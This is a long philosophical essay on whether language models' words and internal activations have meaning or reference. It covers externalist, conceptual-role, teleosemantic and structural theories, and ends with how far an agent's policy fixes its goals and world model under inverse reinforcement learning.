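The claim about "bat" is true only of the vector that enters the model. Later layers combine it with information from the surrounding words, so the activations for "bat" in a story about caves will usually differ from those in a cricket report. A model could therefore have two inner states that affect its output differently, much as Sita's two concepts do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still reply that people could interpret those states in many ways. Their second premise then depends on a theory of what activations represent and gets little support from the ambiguity of "bat".

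They explain the apparent meaning of outputs as a useful pretence. If an ant's trail in the sand happens to spell out the sentence about the bat, a passer-by may read it as if a competent English speaker had written it. They call this *ersatz meaning* and think chatbot users can gain real knowledge by reading outputs the same way.

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald instead compare a model to a photocopier, whose copies get their meaning from the original. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of a book is meaningful, but deny that models preserve meaning in this way. They imagine that the people who write the training text speak English*, a language with the same syntax as English but very different meanings. If the statistics of the text stayed the same, training would plausibly produce the same weights and outputs. They infer that the outputs do not depend on whether anyone could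 understand them.

The inference seems hasty, because a photocopier would also make the same marks whether the original was in English or English*, and the copy would still have the original's meaning. A better reason for doubt is that models write new sentences, combining borrowed words in ways that nobody may have intended, whereas a photocopy gets its meaning from one author's text.

### Cappelen and Dever's alternative to intentions

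In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) drop the requirement of intentions. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that gives a loan applicant called Lucie a credit score of 550. They ask what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness.

For some programs, the computation is enough to explain what an output means. A short program outputs "5009 is a prime number" because it has tried dividing 5009 by every whole number from 2 to 5008 and found no exact divisor. Nobody can explain SmartCredit's outputs this way from the network's 150,000 or so connections. Some people conclude that its outputs have no content, and others look for better ways to analyse the network. Cappelen and Dever think both groups are wrong to focus on the network's internals. Human brains are also networks too complicated to read, and externalists explain the content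 of people's thoughts and words partly by their surroundings and communities. Similarly, nobody could find out why a dollar bill is valuable by studying its molecules. Cappelen and Dever allow that a system's internal state may help determine what its outputs are about.

Cappelen and Dever also think philosophers have tied externalism too closely to human beings. An externalist might say that a man's visual experience represents a snake, rather than a striped shape, because his ancestors needed to notice snakes. SmartCredit has no ancestors, has never pointed at something and named it, as in Kripke's baptisms, and has no intention to use words as others do. They propose *anthropocentric abstraction*, which means keeping the general pattern of a theory and removing the parts peculiar to humans.

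Cappelen and Dever replace baptism with training. Programmers label past borrowers as high or low risk, score the network by how well its answers match the labels, and adjust its weights to improve the score. Cappelen and Dever say this process *anchors* the network's output to the property of being high risk.

It isn't obvious which property the network is anchored to. If the programmers wrongly label borrowers A, B and C as high risk, it might be anchored to *high risk*, or to *high risk or one of A, B and C*. The scoring method can matter too. Suppose the network gives a borrower who really is high risk a 0.001 chance of being so, instead of 0.01. The penalty rises by less than 2% under the Brier score, which squares errors, but by 50% under log loss. If bitcoin speculators are especially hard to assess, the network might represent *high risk* according to a theory that relies on one score,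 and *being a bitcoin speculator or some other kind of high-risk borrower* according to a theory that relies on the other.

To choose between such theories, Cappelen and Dever adapt a principle of Williamson's and recommend whichever theory would give the people interpreting the system the most knowledge. Which theory that is can depend on how many bitcoin speculators apply for loans and whether the bank lends to them. But an interpretation can be useful without being correct. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use a similar principle to choose ersatz meanings, and they say it is unclear why the principle should show that outputs really have the meanings we find useful.

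The theory also needs some work to extend to language models, because nobody labels most of their training text and the score compares a predicted token with the token that actually came next. A strict analogy with SmartCredit might anchor a model's output to tokens rather than things. Cappelen and Dever's separate proposal for names fits better. It allows a system to refer to an object if that object is the *dominant causal source* of a body of information the system received in training.

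Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that many people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer's career was the source of most of the relevant training text, a bank's chatbot would refer to the boxer even when it told another Muhammad his credit score. An externalist could avoid this result by saying that the prompt helps fix reference along with the training data, since the name in the reply comes from the customer's own record.

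### Meaning from roles

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) give an internalist answer to the octopus argument. According to Søgaard's *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (2025), they think models can learn how expressions relate to one another without learning what those expressions refer to, and they point out that many meaningful terms have no discernible referent.

Their view draws on *conceptual role semantics*, which says that a word's meaning depends on the role of the associated concept in reasoning or in guiding action. For example, anyone who uses "and" normally will infer "A and B" from A together with B, and will infer either one from "A and B". If a model is disposed to follow the same rules, it means the same by "and" as we do. Ordinary nouns have much richer roles, which include inferences such as the one from "she bought a car" to "she bought a vehicle".

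Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, defend an internalist view against Mandelkern and Linzen. According to Søgaard, they accept that the externalist account may be right for some parts of speech but deny that it explains reference in general. He groups them with Piantadosi and Hill.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a pattern of roles can describe many different things. An electronic AND-gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, but the numbers could stand for high and low voltage or for bright and dim lights. If 1 stands for false and 0 for true, the same gate computes "or". They conclude that "and" expresses conjunction only if the expressions it joins already have propositional content.

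The word "water" has the same relations to "river", "drink" and "wet" on Earth and on Twin Earth, so these relations can't determine whether it refers to H2O or XYZ. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, since they claim only that models have meaning without reference. It is a more serious problem for an internalist who wants such relations to determine reference as well as meaning.

Søgaard thinks this objection understates what structure can do. Word vectors are arranged so similarly across languages that researchers can extract bilingual dictionaries without any sample translations. Researchers have also found similarities between the vectors of language models and image models. Søgaard argues that these similarities would be impossible if models had learned only relations between words. He concludes that models have at least *weak* reference, a relation to other representations of the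 world, if not *strong* reference, a relation to the world itself. But since H2O and XYZ look alike, comparing word vectors with photographs wouldn't reveal which liquid a word refers to.

### Søgaard's classification

Søgaard sorts the positions according to three questions: whether models have *inferential semantics*, which concerns relations between expressions; whether they have reference; and where reference comes from. Of the sixteen possible combinations of answers, he finds five in the literature and defends a sixth.

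| Position | Inferential semantics | Reference from internal structure | Reference from outside causes | Defenders he names include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | Bender and Koller |
| 2 | yes | no | no | Piantadosi and Hill; Baggio and Murphy |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | Søgaard in earlier work |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | Mandelkern and Linzen; Cappelen and Dever; Koch |
| 5 | yes | no | only for chatbots trained on human feedback | Patrick Butlin |
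| 6 | yes | yes | yes | Søgaard |

Hattiangadi and Schoubye are closest to the first position. In the sixth, Søgaard suggests that internal structure naturally fixes colour concepts, but that communicative chains more naturally explain what proper names refer to.

Søgaard challenges the view that only chatbots refer by imagining a language model that already handles dialogue so well that feedback training leaves its weights unchanged. The chatbot is then identical to the original model, yet Butlin would have to say that only the chatbot's words refer. Søgaard calls this absurd, especially once people start making copies of both. This won't persuade externalists, who already believe that identical things can differ in reference. Søgaard's own position also allows outside causes to contribute to reference, so it is hard to see how he could rule out every case of this kind.

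He also argues that inherited reference is too easy to get. If training on human text were enough, even a model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would understand language. This is a good objection to a theory of understanding, but reference requires less than understanding does, as Luke shows.

### One set of weights, two planets

Suppose laboratories on Earth and Twin Earth each train a language model on texts written before anyone knew the chemistry of the liquid called "water" there. The texts, initial weights and training steps are the same on both planets, so the finished models are identical. Given the same prompt, each outputs "Water fills the lake."

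| View | Earth model's "water" | Twin Earth model's "water" |
|---|---|---|
| Mandelkern and Linzen | H2O | XYZ |
| Ostertag | H2O, if models have referential intentions or don't need them | XYZ, on the same condition |
| Koch, if "water" is a paradigm term | H2O | XYZ |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | nothing, though readers give it an ersatz meaning | nothing, though readers give it an ersatz meaning |
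| Cappelen and Dever, if training anchors the word | H2O | XYZ |
| Piantadosi and Hill | a role, but no referent | the same role, but no referent |
| Internal structure only (position 3) | whatever fits the structure | the same |
| Chatbots only (position 5) | nothing before feedback from people on Earth, then H2O | nothing before feedback from people on Twin Earth, then XYZ |
| Søgaard (position 6) | H2O, if outside causes fix this word | XYZ, on the same condition |

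Some views assign different referents to the words of two models with identical weights, activations and context windows. If any of these views is right, those internal states don't by themselves determine what a model's words refer to. The same is true if the two models' stored memories also match. What determines reference must then include where the words came from.

Suppose someone sends a copy of the Earth model's file to the laboratory on Twin Earth, which stores it on the same disk as its own identical file. If copying preserves reference, the two files' outputs refer to different liquids. If the staff lose the labels, they cannot tell which file is which by examining them. Cappelen and Dever raise a similar question about a network that learns to recognise ducks in Oslo and is then emailed to Austin.

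Once people on Twin Earth start using the Earth model, the word "water" in its replies has a second source of reference. If a user asks, "Is the water in this lake deep?" and the model replies, "The water is deep," its word may follow the user's usage and refer to XYZ. In an unprompted essay about water, it may still refer to H2O. The same issue arises for the agents at the two companies, since each learned "exports" from the writing of many communities and then receives the word in one operator's instruction. If an agent's reply picks up the word from that instruction, the word can have that company's meaning even though the model's weights have never changed.

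## What makes an activation inside a network represent something?

Even if a model's words refer to things through the people who wrote its training text, the activations that produce those words may not represent anything. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) lists relations that might give a vector its content: those to environmental inputs, behaviour, training examples or other vectors. Each relation would make the vector's content depend on a different set of facts.

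Suppose that whenever an agent's listing tool returns no file names, the same pattern of activations, Z, appears in a middle layer of the model, and the model then reports that there is nothing to delete. Does Z represent that the folder is empty, and if so, what makes it represent that?

### Information

Smoke carries information about fire because the two reliably occur together. Fred Dretske gave this idea a strict form in 1981. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains, a state of type R *indicates* a condition C if and only if

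**P(C | R) = 1,**

given certain background conditions. C need not cause R, but the connection can't be a coincidence. In one of Dretske's examples, a ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, provided that only people ring doorbells in that neighbourhood. If squirrels started ringing them too, the same sound would no longer indicate a visitor.

The inner state and the regularities that link it to its surroundings therefore together determine what the state indicates. Z indicates that the folder is empty if, where the agent works, Z occurs only when the folder is empty. Suppose that on some servers the tool also returns no names when the agent lacks permission to read the folder. If engineers connect the agent to one of these servers, Z stops indicating an empty folder, although nothing inside the agent has changed. At best, it now indicates that the folder is empty or unreadable.

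Representing something takes more than indicating it, because a state can't indicate something false. An agent that reports an unreadable folder of customer records as empty seems to have made a mistake, and a theory of representation should allow for mistakes.

### Dogs, and foxes at night

Dropping the demand for perfect reliability doesn't solve this problem. On the crude causal theory, a state represents whatever causes states of its type. Fodor pointed out that this leaves no room for error. Suppose a visual state is usually caused by dogs, but occasionally by a fox at night. The state then represents *dog or fox at night*, so a person who is in that state while looking at a fox at night has made no mistake. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, because the theory puts an "or" in contents that shouldn't have one.

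Collecting better statistics makes matters worse. Suppose the state occurs 100 times, 95 times with a dog present and 5 times with a fox at night. Then:

- P(dog | state) = 0.95
- P(dog or fox at night | state) = 1

Anyone who looked for the condition that best fits the state would choose the disjunction.

The problem also arises when no one has made a mistake. The Encyclopedia describes a man who thinks of his childhood cat because a friend is talking about a childhood dog. On the crude theory, his thought would be about cats or talk of dogs, rather than just cats.

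A dog causes the visual state through reflected light and an image on the retina, and both correlate with the state at least as well as the dog does. For Z, the causal chain runs from the folder through the tool's reply to the tokens in the context window. Z correlates perfectly with the tokens, so correlation alone suggests that it represents an empty listing rather than an empty folder. That would suit internalists, since duplicates always have the same listing in their context windows, but then we could not learn from Z what the agent takes the world to be like.

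### Functions that come from selection

Teleosemantics allows for error because a thing can fail to perform its function. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped their owners survive by pumping it. A heart that stops pumping still has that function. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but this is not their function, since the noise didn't help their owners survive. Similarly, a state may have the function of indicating dogs because evolution or learning preserved it as a result of its occurring with dogs. When a fox triggers the state, the state fails to perform its function and so misrepresents the fox as a dog.

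Dretske adopted a view of this kind in the 1980s. Roughly, a state represents C if selection or learning recruited it both to indicate C and to cause a certain movement. The inner state and its history then fix what the state represents. Z could therefore still represent that the folder is empty on a server where it no longer indicates this.

Function can distinguish a heart's pumping from its thumping, but it can't always decide between two properties that both contributed to survival. Frogs dart their tongues at anything small, dark and moving, and this habit fed their ancestors. Ruth Millikan asks what had to be true for the systems that use a representation, which she calls its *consumers*, to do the things that kept them in existence. The frog's prey-catching system fed the frog only when there was food in front of it, so Millikan takes the content to be *frog food*. Karen Neander instead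 asks what the visual system was selected to respond to. The frog's eyes can't detect nutritional value, so she takes the content to be roughly *something small, dark and moving*. Shea's view is closer to Millikan's. Williams (2025) reports in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that Shea thinks the frog's habit became stable because the small black things were usually flies, or nutritious, and that this determines what counts as a successful snap.

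Their disagreement also applies to Z. Suppose training rewarded the agent for finishing jobs, and an empty folder was usually a sign that a job was finished. Z may then represent *the job is finished* on Millikan's approach and *the folder is empty* on Neander's. If the folder is empty only because an earlier export failed, the first content is false and the second is true.

Dretske had a similar worry about certain ocean bacteria. Tiny magnets inside them lead them down towards sediment without oxygen, where they thrive, but a person with a bar magnet can lead them up to their deaths. In that case the magnets have failed if their function is to indicate oxygen-free conditions, but not if it is to indicate magnetic north. For a time, Dretske held that a creature represents a particular thing only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect it. By that standard, an agent that could check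 a folder by listing it, asking for its size or reading a log would have a better claim to represent the folder itself, rather than one kind of text. Barry Loewer objected that a creature stops learning when it dies, so the set of ways it can detect something is eventually fixed. A model whose weights no longer change is in much the same position, except that it can still learn within a context window.

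Wu (2026) argues in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* that theories such as Dretske's cannot explain how a system first comes to represent anything. On this argument, Dretske's learning period already assumes a system organised to use the indicator. This seems manageable for neural networks, because even random initial weights pass every activation on to later layers, so training can improve a use that already exists. But Wu distinguishes a *statistical encoding*, which compresses regularities in data, from a state that a system uses according to what it is about. Improving how a network uses an encoding may not turn it into such a state.

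### Newman's problem

According to structural theories, a set of inner states represents a domain at least partly because relations among the states mirror relations among things in the domain, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Williams gives the example of place cells in a rat's hippocampus. Each cell is most active in one location, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together.

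This looks promising for internalists, because the relations among a network's activations are inside the network. Suppose pattern Z occurs when a listing contains no names, b when it contains ten, and c when it contains forty, and the three patterns lie in that order along some direction in the space of possible activations. Their order mirrors the relation *has fewer files than* among three folders.

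The mathematician Max Newman raised a problem for theories of this kind in a 1928 reply to Bertrand Russell. Bare structure fits any domain with the right number of members. For example, we can pair Z with a teapot, b with the Moon and c with Napoleon, then define a relation S that holds in exactly the three cases in the last column.

| Patterns | Three folders | Three unrelated things |
|---|---|---|
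| Z is below b | the empty folder has fewer files than the ten-file folder | S holds between the teapot and the Moon |
| b is below c | the ten-file folder has fewer files than the forty-file folder | S holds between the Moon and Napoleon |
| Z is below c | the empty folder has fewer files than the forty-file folder | S holds between the teapot and Napoleon |

One pattern is below another exactly when the relation S holds between the things paired with them, so the correspondence is perfect. The only fact we needed about the teapot, the Moon and Napoleon was that there are three of them. In logic, any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation. Three things form nine ordered pairs, which gives 2⁹ = 512 relations, and six of these put the three in a line. Structure alone therefore allows Z to stand for any of the three.

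Ruling out S as artificial and allowing only natural relations, such as *has fewer files than*, doesn't explain why that relation is the right one. *Has more files than* is just as natural, and if the patterns mirror that, Z represents the fullest folder. *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations* (2026) states that a formal interpretation doesn't create content or explain why a particular referent is correct. Even if everyone agrees on *has fewer files than*, three folders on the live server will match the patterns exactly as well as their copies on the disposable server.

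According to one hypothesis, the internal structures of different models become more alike as the models grow, because all of them are approaching the structure of a single reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* cites a 2026 reply by Gröger and others, who proved that larger models offer more opportunities for chance correlations. When they corrected for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared, but some of the more local ones remained.

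### Structure that a system exploits

Williams accepts that correspondences are cheap, and asks when one of them explains what a system does. He requires two things:

- **Causal sensitivity.** Later processing must respond to the relations among the inner states. Neurons may differ slightly in colour, and their hues may happen to mirror something in the environment, but no process in the brain responds to the hues.
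- **Success relevance.** The system must do better at its task the more closely its states match the domain. Distances in a frog's neural activity could by chance mirror distances between asteroids, but this wouldn't help the frog to catch anything.

There is some evidence of causal sensitivity in language models. Merullo and colleagues found that when models are asked for the capital of Poland, they add a vector to their activations in some layers, which changes the output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector when a model was about to output "China" could produce "Beijing". Often, though, it only made the right city more likely, and it had no effect in 37% of cases.

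Success relevance depends on the model's task. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków and almost nobody hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name capitals but succeeds if its task is to predict the next word. Williams follows Shea in using the model's training history to decide what its task is. Pre-training scores predictions the same way whether or not the text is true, so a model with only pre-training has the task of producing probable text. Training on human feedback penalises false answers because they are false, so accuracy can become part of the task.

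A model whose task is to produce probable text might still represent geography as a step towards doing so. For example, to imitate somebody who is bad at geography, it might start from the true capitals and alter them. Or it might rely entirely on which words occur together. Chen and colleagues pushed the activations of two fairly small models away from the values that matched a city's true coordinates, and the models became worse at naming the city's country. Williams points out that neither model had received human feedback, so their success should have been judged by how probable their text was rather than by whether their answers were true. Chen and colleagues also made no comparison with word statistics.

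He concludes that a structural correspondence alone doesn't make a language model represent the world, but that being confined to text doesn't prevent a model from doing so. Further experiments are needed to determine whether any model exploits such a correspondence. His requirements also make structure much less appealing to internalists, because what a state represents now depends partly on the outside domain and on the history that determines what counts as success.

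### Use downstream

The causal sensitivity requirement suggests a simpler theory, on which a state represents whatever later processes treat it as standing for. Harding, whose account Williams discusses, sets three conditions for representation in language models. One is that the model uses the state, which Harding tests by changing the state and observing the effects. For example, a researcher could copy Z from a run with an empty folder into a run with forty files. If the model then reports that there is nothing to delete, it is using Z.

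If use ends at the model's output, the base is just the weights, activations and context, and duplicates always use their states in the same way. But "nothing to delete" is an equally suitable response to an empty folder, an empty listing and a finished job, so this kind of use doesn't determine which of them the state represents, just as an electronic gate's behaviour didn't determine whether it computed "and" or "or". Counting effects on the server would narrow the choice but also add the server to the base. Millikan avoids the difficulty by counting only the uses that helped keep the consumer in existence, so her account depends on history.

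### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, combine information with selection. They ask how a model's vectors could have meaning that doesn't depend on people interpreting them. They call such meaning *intrinsic*, but this doesn't make them internalists, because it may still depend on the model's surroundings and past. A state has it, in their view, if it meets two conditions:

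1. It carries information about something in the world, perhaps through a long causal chain.
2. Evolution, learning or training selected it because it carried that information.

They argue that training text gives models the required information indirectly, through the same chains of communication that let most people think about enriched uranium without having been near it. Williams is less confident, because people constantly talk about things that are absent, future or fictional, so the appearance of a word is often a poor sign that the thing it names is present.

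The selection condition is harder to meet, because the training task appears to concern only text. Coelho Mollo and Millière give two arguments that it can be met.

Suppose that during fine-tuning, judges compare pairs of answers and pick the more accurate one. Training then makes the preferred answers more probable and the rejected ones less so, which selects internal states that help produce true answers. Whether an answer is true depends on the world. Grindrod objects that models are already impressive without fine-tuning, so it would be odd if such a marginal procedure determined whether their states have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how well a model performs is a separate matter from whether its states have content.

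The disjunction problem seems a more serious difficulty. Judges reward answers they believe are accurate, so training may select states that track either the truth or whatever judges mistake for it. The argument is stronger when something checks the result directly, such as a test of whether the folder is empty.

Coelho Mollo and Millière make this argument more tentatively for pre-training. There are far more descriptions than situations, so a model can predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising the descriptions. Their best evidence comes from a model that was trained on transcripts of Othello games and has activations that track the state of the board. They expect such tracking only in limited domains, since most text doesn't follow rules as strict as Othello's. Williams would add that a state that tracks the world in order to predict text still belongs to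 a system whose task is to predict text. The two positions are compatible, because a part can have a function that the whole system does not.

If selection is what matters, a model doesn't need eyes or a body to represent things. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that fine-tuning can ground a model that handles only text, and that having eyes or a body isn't sufficient for grounding. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and its only standard of success is making the right matches. In the robot system SayCan, a language model divides an instruction into steps for a separate controller to carry out, but nobody trains the language model on whether the robot succeeds. Attaching the robot therefore adds nothing to what the model's states represent. Training a single network to turn images and instructions into successful movements, as engineers did with the later system RT-2, probably does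 add something.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's verdict on SayCan follows from the theory. Their verdict on CLIP is less convincing, though they say only that it is doubtful whether CLIP qualifies. If tracking the board is an economical way to predict Othello moves, tracking dogs may be an economical way to match photographs of dogs with captions about them.

Commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post about the paper, Wojciech Kryszak objects that people also tune the internal states of simple industrial controllers to guide successful behaviour. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, such a controller might represent things too. They could accept this, since they claim only that some states have content, not that the systems understand anything.

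### Chance-made weights and copied weights

Coelho Mollo and Millière apply their conditions to a machine version of Davidson's swampman, a model whose random weights happen to match those of a trained model. They hold that this model's states represent nothing, because no process selected them, so nothing makes one output a success and another a failure. Even brief fine-tuning would start to change this.

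They also imagine a model that has only been pre-trained but happens to have the same weights as a fine-tuned one. Its states would have whatever content pre-training can provide, but not the content that the other model's states get from fine-tuning. Søgaard called a similar conclusion about chatbots' words absurd.

*Teleosemantics & Swampman* reports a reply from David Papineau, who defends the appeal to history by comparing teleosemantics to the claim that water is H2O. Being able to imagine a lookalike such as XYZ is no evidence against the claim that water is H2O. If he is right, the intuition that a swampman has thoughts is likewise no evidence against teleosemantics. The trained model and its accidental twin would then be a counterexample to internalism, however improbable the twin is.

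*Teleosemantics & Swampman* also considers dropping history as a requirement for content. A thing is *historically optimised* to fit the world if some process made it fit. It is *structurally optimised* if we can predict its features well by supposing that it fits. The chance-made weights are optimised only in the structural sense. If that is enough for content, then gas particles somewhere in the universe have meant something when they happened to spell "1+1=2". A commenter on the essay suggests avoiding this conclusion on the grounds that the gas, unlike a swampman, has no mechanism that produces the symbols and none that uses them. The chance-made model would have both mechanisms. The commenter admits to drifting towards internalism.

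A copied file is a different case because it has an ancestor. Its numbers come from the original, so if training had produced other weights, the copy would have had those instead. Selection theories already have to allow for inheritance, since a newborn's heart has a function before it has helped anyone survive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neander and Alex Rosenberg assign functions by tracing a trait's lineage through whatever mechanisms pass it on. Copying a file seems to be a simple mechanism of this kind.

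Here is how the theories treat Z in three identical files, each running an agent with the same reliable listing tool:

| What fixes content | Trained file | Its copy | Chance-made file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information alone | Z indicates an empty folder | the same | the same |
| Selection | Z represents what training selected it for | the same, by inheritance | nothing, until feedback begins |
| Structure alone | Z fits something in any domain of the right size | the same | the same |
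| Structure that the system exploits, with success fixed by history | the folder, if its structure explains past success | the same, by inheritance | nothing, until feedback begins |
| Use up to the output | Z has the role of leading to "nothing to delete" | the same | the same |

An original and its copy can still come to represent different things. Some philosophers hold that only recent selection determines function, so an emu's wings no longer have the function of flight. If the laboratory on Twin Earth keeps using the file from Earth because its answers about the local liquid are useful, then on this view its states might gradually come to represent XYZ, even if no one changes the weights.

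### Functions from present use

An abstract for a 2026 conference, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, questions whether training history should matter at all. AI systems are artefacts, so people's intentions may give their parts functions. A system has a *deployment function* to do something if people design, deploy or use it for that purpose. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, for example, then the chatbot has that function, even if it was trained only to predict text. A component's function is whatever it does that contributes to the system's function.

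According to the abstract, people's intentions can give an activation pattern a function even if no engineer knows about the pattern. Its example is ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form tiny plates that resist fractures. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive the sea, so forming plates is a function of the minerals. Similarly, Z has the function of carrying information about the folder if that is how it helps the agent do the job its operator gave it. When the folder is merely unreadable, Z fails in this function and misrepresents the folder.

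Both kinds of function allow for malfunction and error. The main argument for deployment functions is that they suit researchers who examine models' insides, since they usually want to know how a part contributes to the job people are using the model for now. Deployment functions also avoid the swampman problem, because a model file produced by chance would have representational content as soon as somebody put it to work.

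But a system's designers, the company that deploys it and its users may each want something different from it. The definition then gives the system several functions, and Z may have several contents. It is also less clear that these contents are intrinsic in Coelho Mollo and Millière's sense, because they depend on what other minds want from the system, even if not on how those minds interpret its states. The change does not help internalists either, because content now depends on people's present intentions instead of the history of training. Two operators could give different contents to the same pattern in the same model by using the model for different jobs.

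## Does an agent's policy fix its goals and its model of the world?

An agent's *policy*, the rule that determines what it does given what it has observed, can be compatible with several different goals and models of the world. If an agent always presses the left of two buttons, it has the same policy in world A, where that button opens a door, and in world B, where it sounds an alarm. The agent might want the door open in A and the alarm to sound in B. It might want the door open in both worlds and be wrong about what the button does in B. Or it might only want to press the left button in either world.

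An agent's weights fix its policy, but the reverse isn't true. A network that works out what each button does and a machine whose arm is stuck over the left one could behave identically. The policy therefore contains less information than the weights. If the policy fixed an agent's goals, the agent's internal state would fix them too. Internal facts that don't affect behaviour might still fix the goals even if the policy doesn't.

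Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that researchers use any two of policy, goal and world model to infer the third:

| Known | Inferred | Method |
|---|---|---|
| world model and goal | policy | planning |
| policy and world model | goal | inverse reinforcement learning |
| policy and goal | world model | the algorithm that Richens and colleagues derive |

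Anyone who has only the policy, as in the button example, has two unknowns.

### From behaviour to goals

In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an observer who knows the environment tries to work out an agent's *reward function* from its policy. A reward function gives a number to each action in each state, and a policy is optimal if no other policy would earn more reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that a large set of reward functions can make the same policy optimal. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal. In world A, pressing left is optimal whether an open door is worth 1 or 100, and it is still optimal if the agent earns a point for pressing the left button and nothing for the door.

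Ng and Russell suggest choosing a reward function under which the observed policy does much better than other policies. This rules out zero reward, but it doesn't help to decide between the door and the button. Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless, since rewards of 1 and 100 for the same thing give the same preferences. Further observation can reduce the ambiguity. For example, an observer could rewire the buttons so that the right-hand one opens the door, tell the agent, and see whether it changes buttons.

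*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) states the limit formally. Let f be the function that takes each reward function to the policy that an agent with that reward would follow. Someone who sees only the policy can't distinguish two reward functions R₁ and R₂ if f(R₁) = f(R₂). The paper makes the workings of the environment part of f, so worlds A and B have different functions:

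**f_A(reward for an open door) = f_B(reward for the alarm) = press left.**

To infer the reward from the policy, the observer has to make an assumption about which world the agent is adapted to. An internalist could say that the only relevant world is the one the agent *believes* it is in, but then the observer must infer that belief as well.

The function f also includes an assumption about how well the agent pursues its reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) accept in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this assumption will be somewhat wrong in practice. They derive exact conditions on how far an agent may depart from the standard assumptions before inferences about its reward go wrong.

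Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who assumes nothing about the agent's rationality. They split an agent into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner returns that policy when given that reward function. The proof is short because a planner can return the observed policy whatever reward function it is given.

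They describe three trivial pairs of planner and reward that fit any policy. Applied to the button example, they are:

| Planner | Reward | What the agent is like |
|---|---|---|
| takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for pressing left, 0 for right | it wants to press left |
| takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for pressing left, 0 for right | it hates pressing left and always does what it hates most |
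| presses left whatever the reward | 0 for everything | it wants nothing |

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A short program can build each trivial pair from the policy, so these pairs are always among the simplest. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward adds only a few symbols to the program, so we can't tell what a person wants from its opposite by preferring the simplest pair.

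They also argue, without proving it, that any description of a person's goals and biases that people would accept is more complex than the trivial ones. For example, it would have to include how much an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. All of this assumes a reasonable programming language, since an odd enough language could make any pair of goals and biases look simple.

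Because of this ambiguity, a machine assistant that had to act on its guess could do harm. Whatever it does without knowing the reward, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible choice could lose.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. Nobody can get these from observation alone. People often agree when they judge each other's goals, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

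These results concern an observer who knows the whole policy and the whole environment, so even those two together do not fix the reward. An engineer who can look inside the agent has more evidence. Suppose she finds that the button-presser computes a score for each button and then picks the higher score. That makes it hard to maintain that the agent would press left whatever the reward. But she could multiply both scores by −1 and describe the same step as picking the lower one. To say that a high score marks what the agent *wants*, she has to assume that agents generally try to get what they want, which she did not learn from inspecting the machine.

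### From behaviour to a world model

Richens and colleagues infer a world model from a policy and the goals it serves. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other and always sees which state it is in. Each action has a fixed probability, called a *transition probability*, of leading from one state to another. A world model is an estimate of these transition probabilities with a known limit on its error.

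Unlike the button-presser, the agent in the theorem receives goals. Its policy maps a goal and the history so far to an action. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between two or more sequences. A goal's *depth* is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

Richens and colleagues do not assume that the agent plans or that its preferences are consistent. They assume only that it is competent. For every goal up to depth n, it must satisfy a *regret bound*:

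**P(the agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible policy succeeds).**

If δ is 0.1 and the best policy would succeed 80% of the time, the agent has to succeed at least 72% of the time.

To see how the method extracts a transition probability, suppose the left button opens the door with unknown probability P, and the door closes again after each press.

1. Give the agent an either-or goal for its next n presses: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times.
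2. See which alternative the agent pursues. An optimal agent pursues whichever is more likely to succeed.
3. Repeat this with every value of r from 0 to n.
4. Find the value at which the agent switches from "more than r" to "at most r". For an optimal agent this is the median number of openings, which is close to P × (n + 1).

Suppose P is 0.7 and n is 10. With r = 6, "more than 6" succeeds with probability 0.65, so an optimal agent chooses it. With r = 7, "more than 7" succeeds with probability 0.38, so the agent chooses "at most 7". An observer who sees the switch at 7 can infer that P is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 presses and a switch at 70, the range narrows to between about 0.69 and 0.70.

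A less competent agent may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise. If P̂ is the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

**|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).**

For P = 0.7 this gives:

| Depth n | δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 101 | 0.9 | 0.20 |
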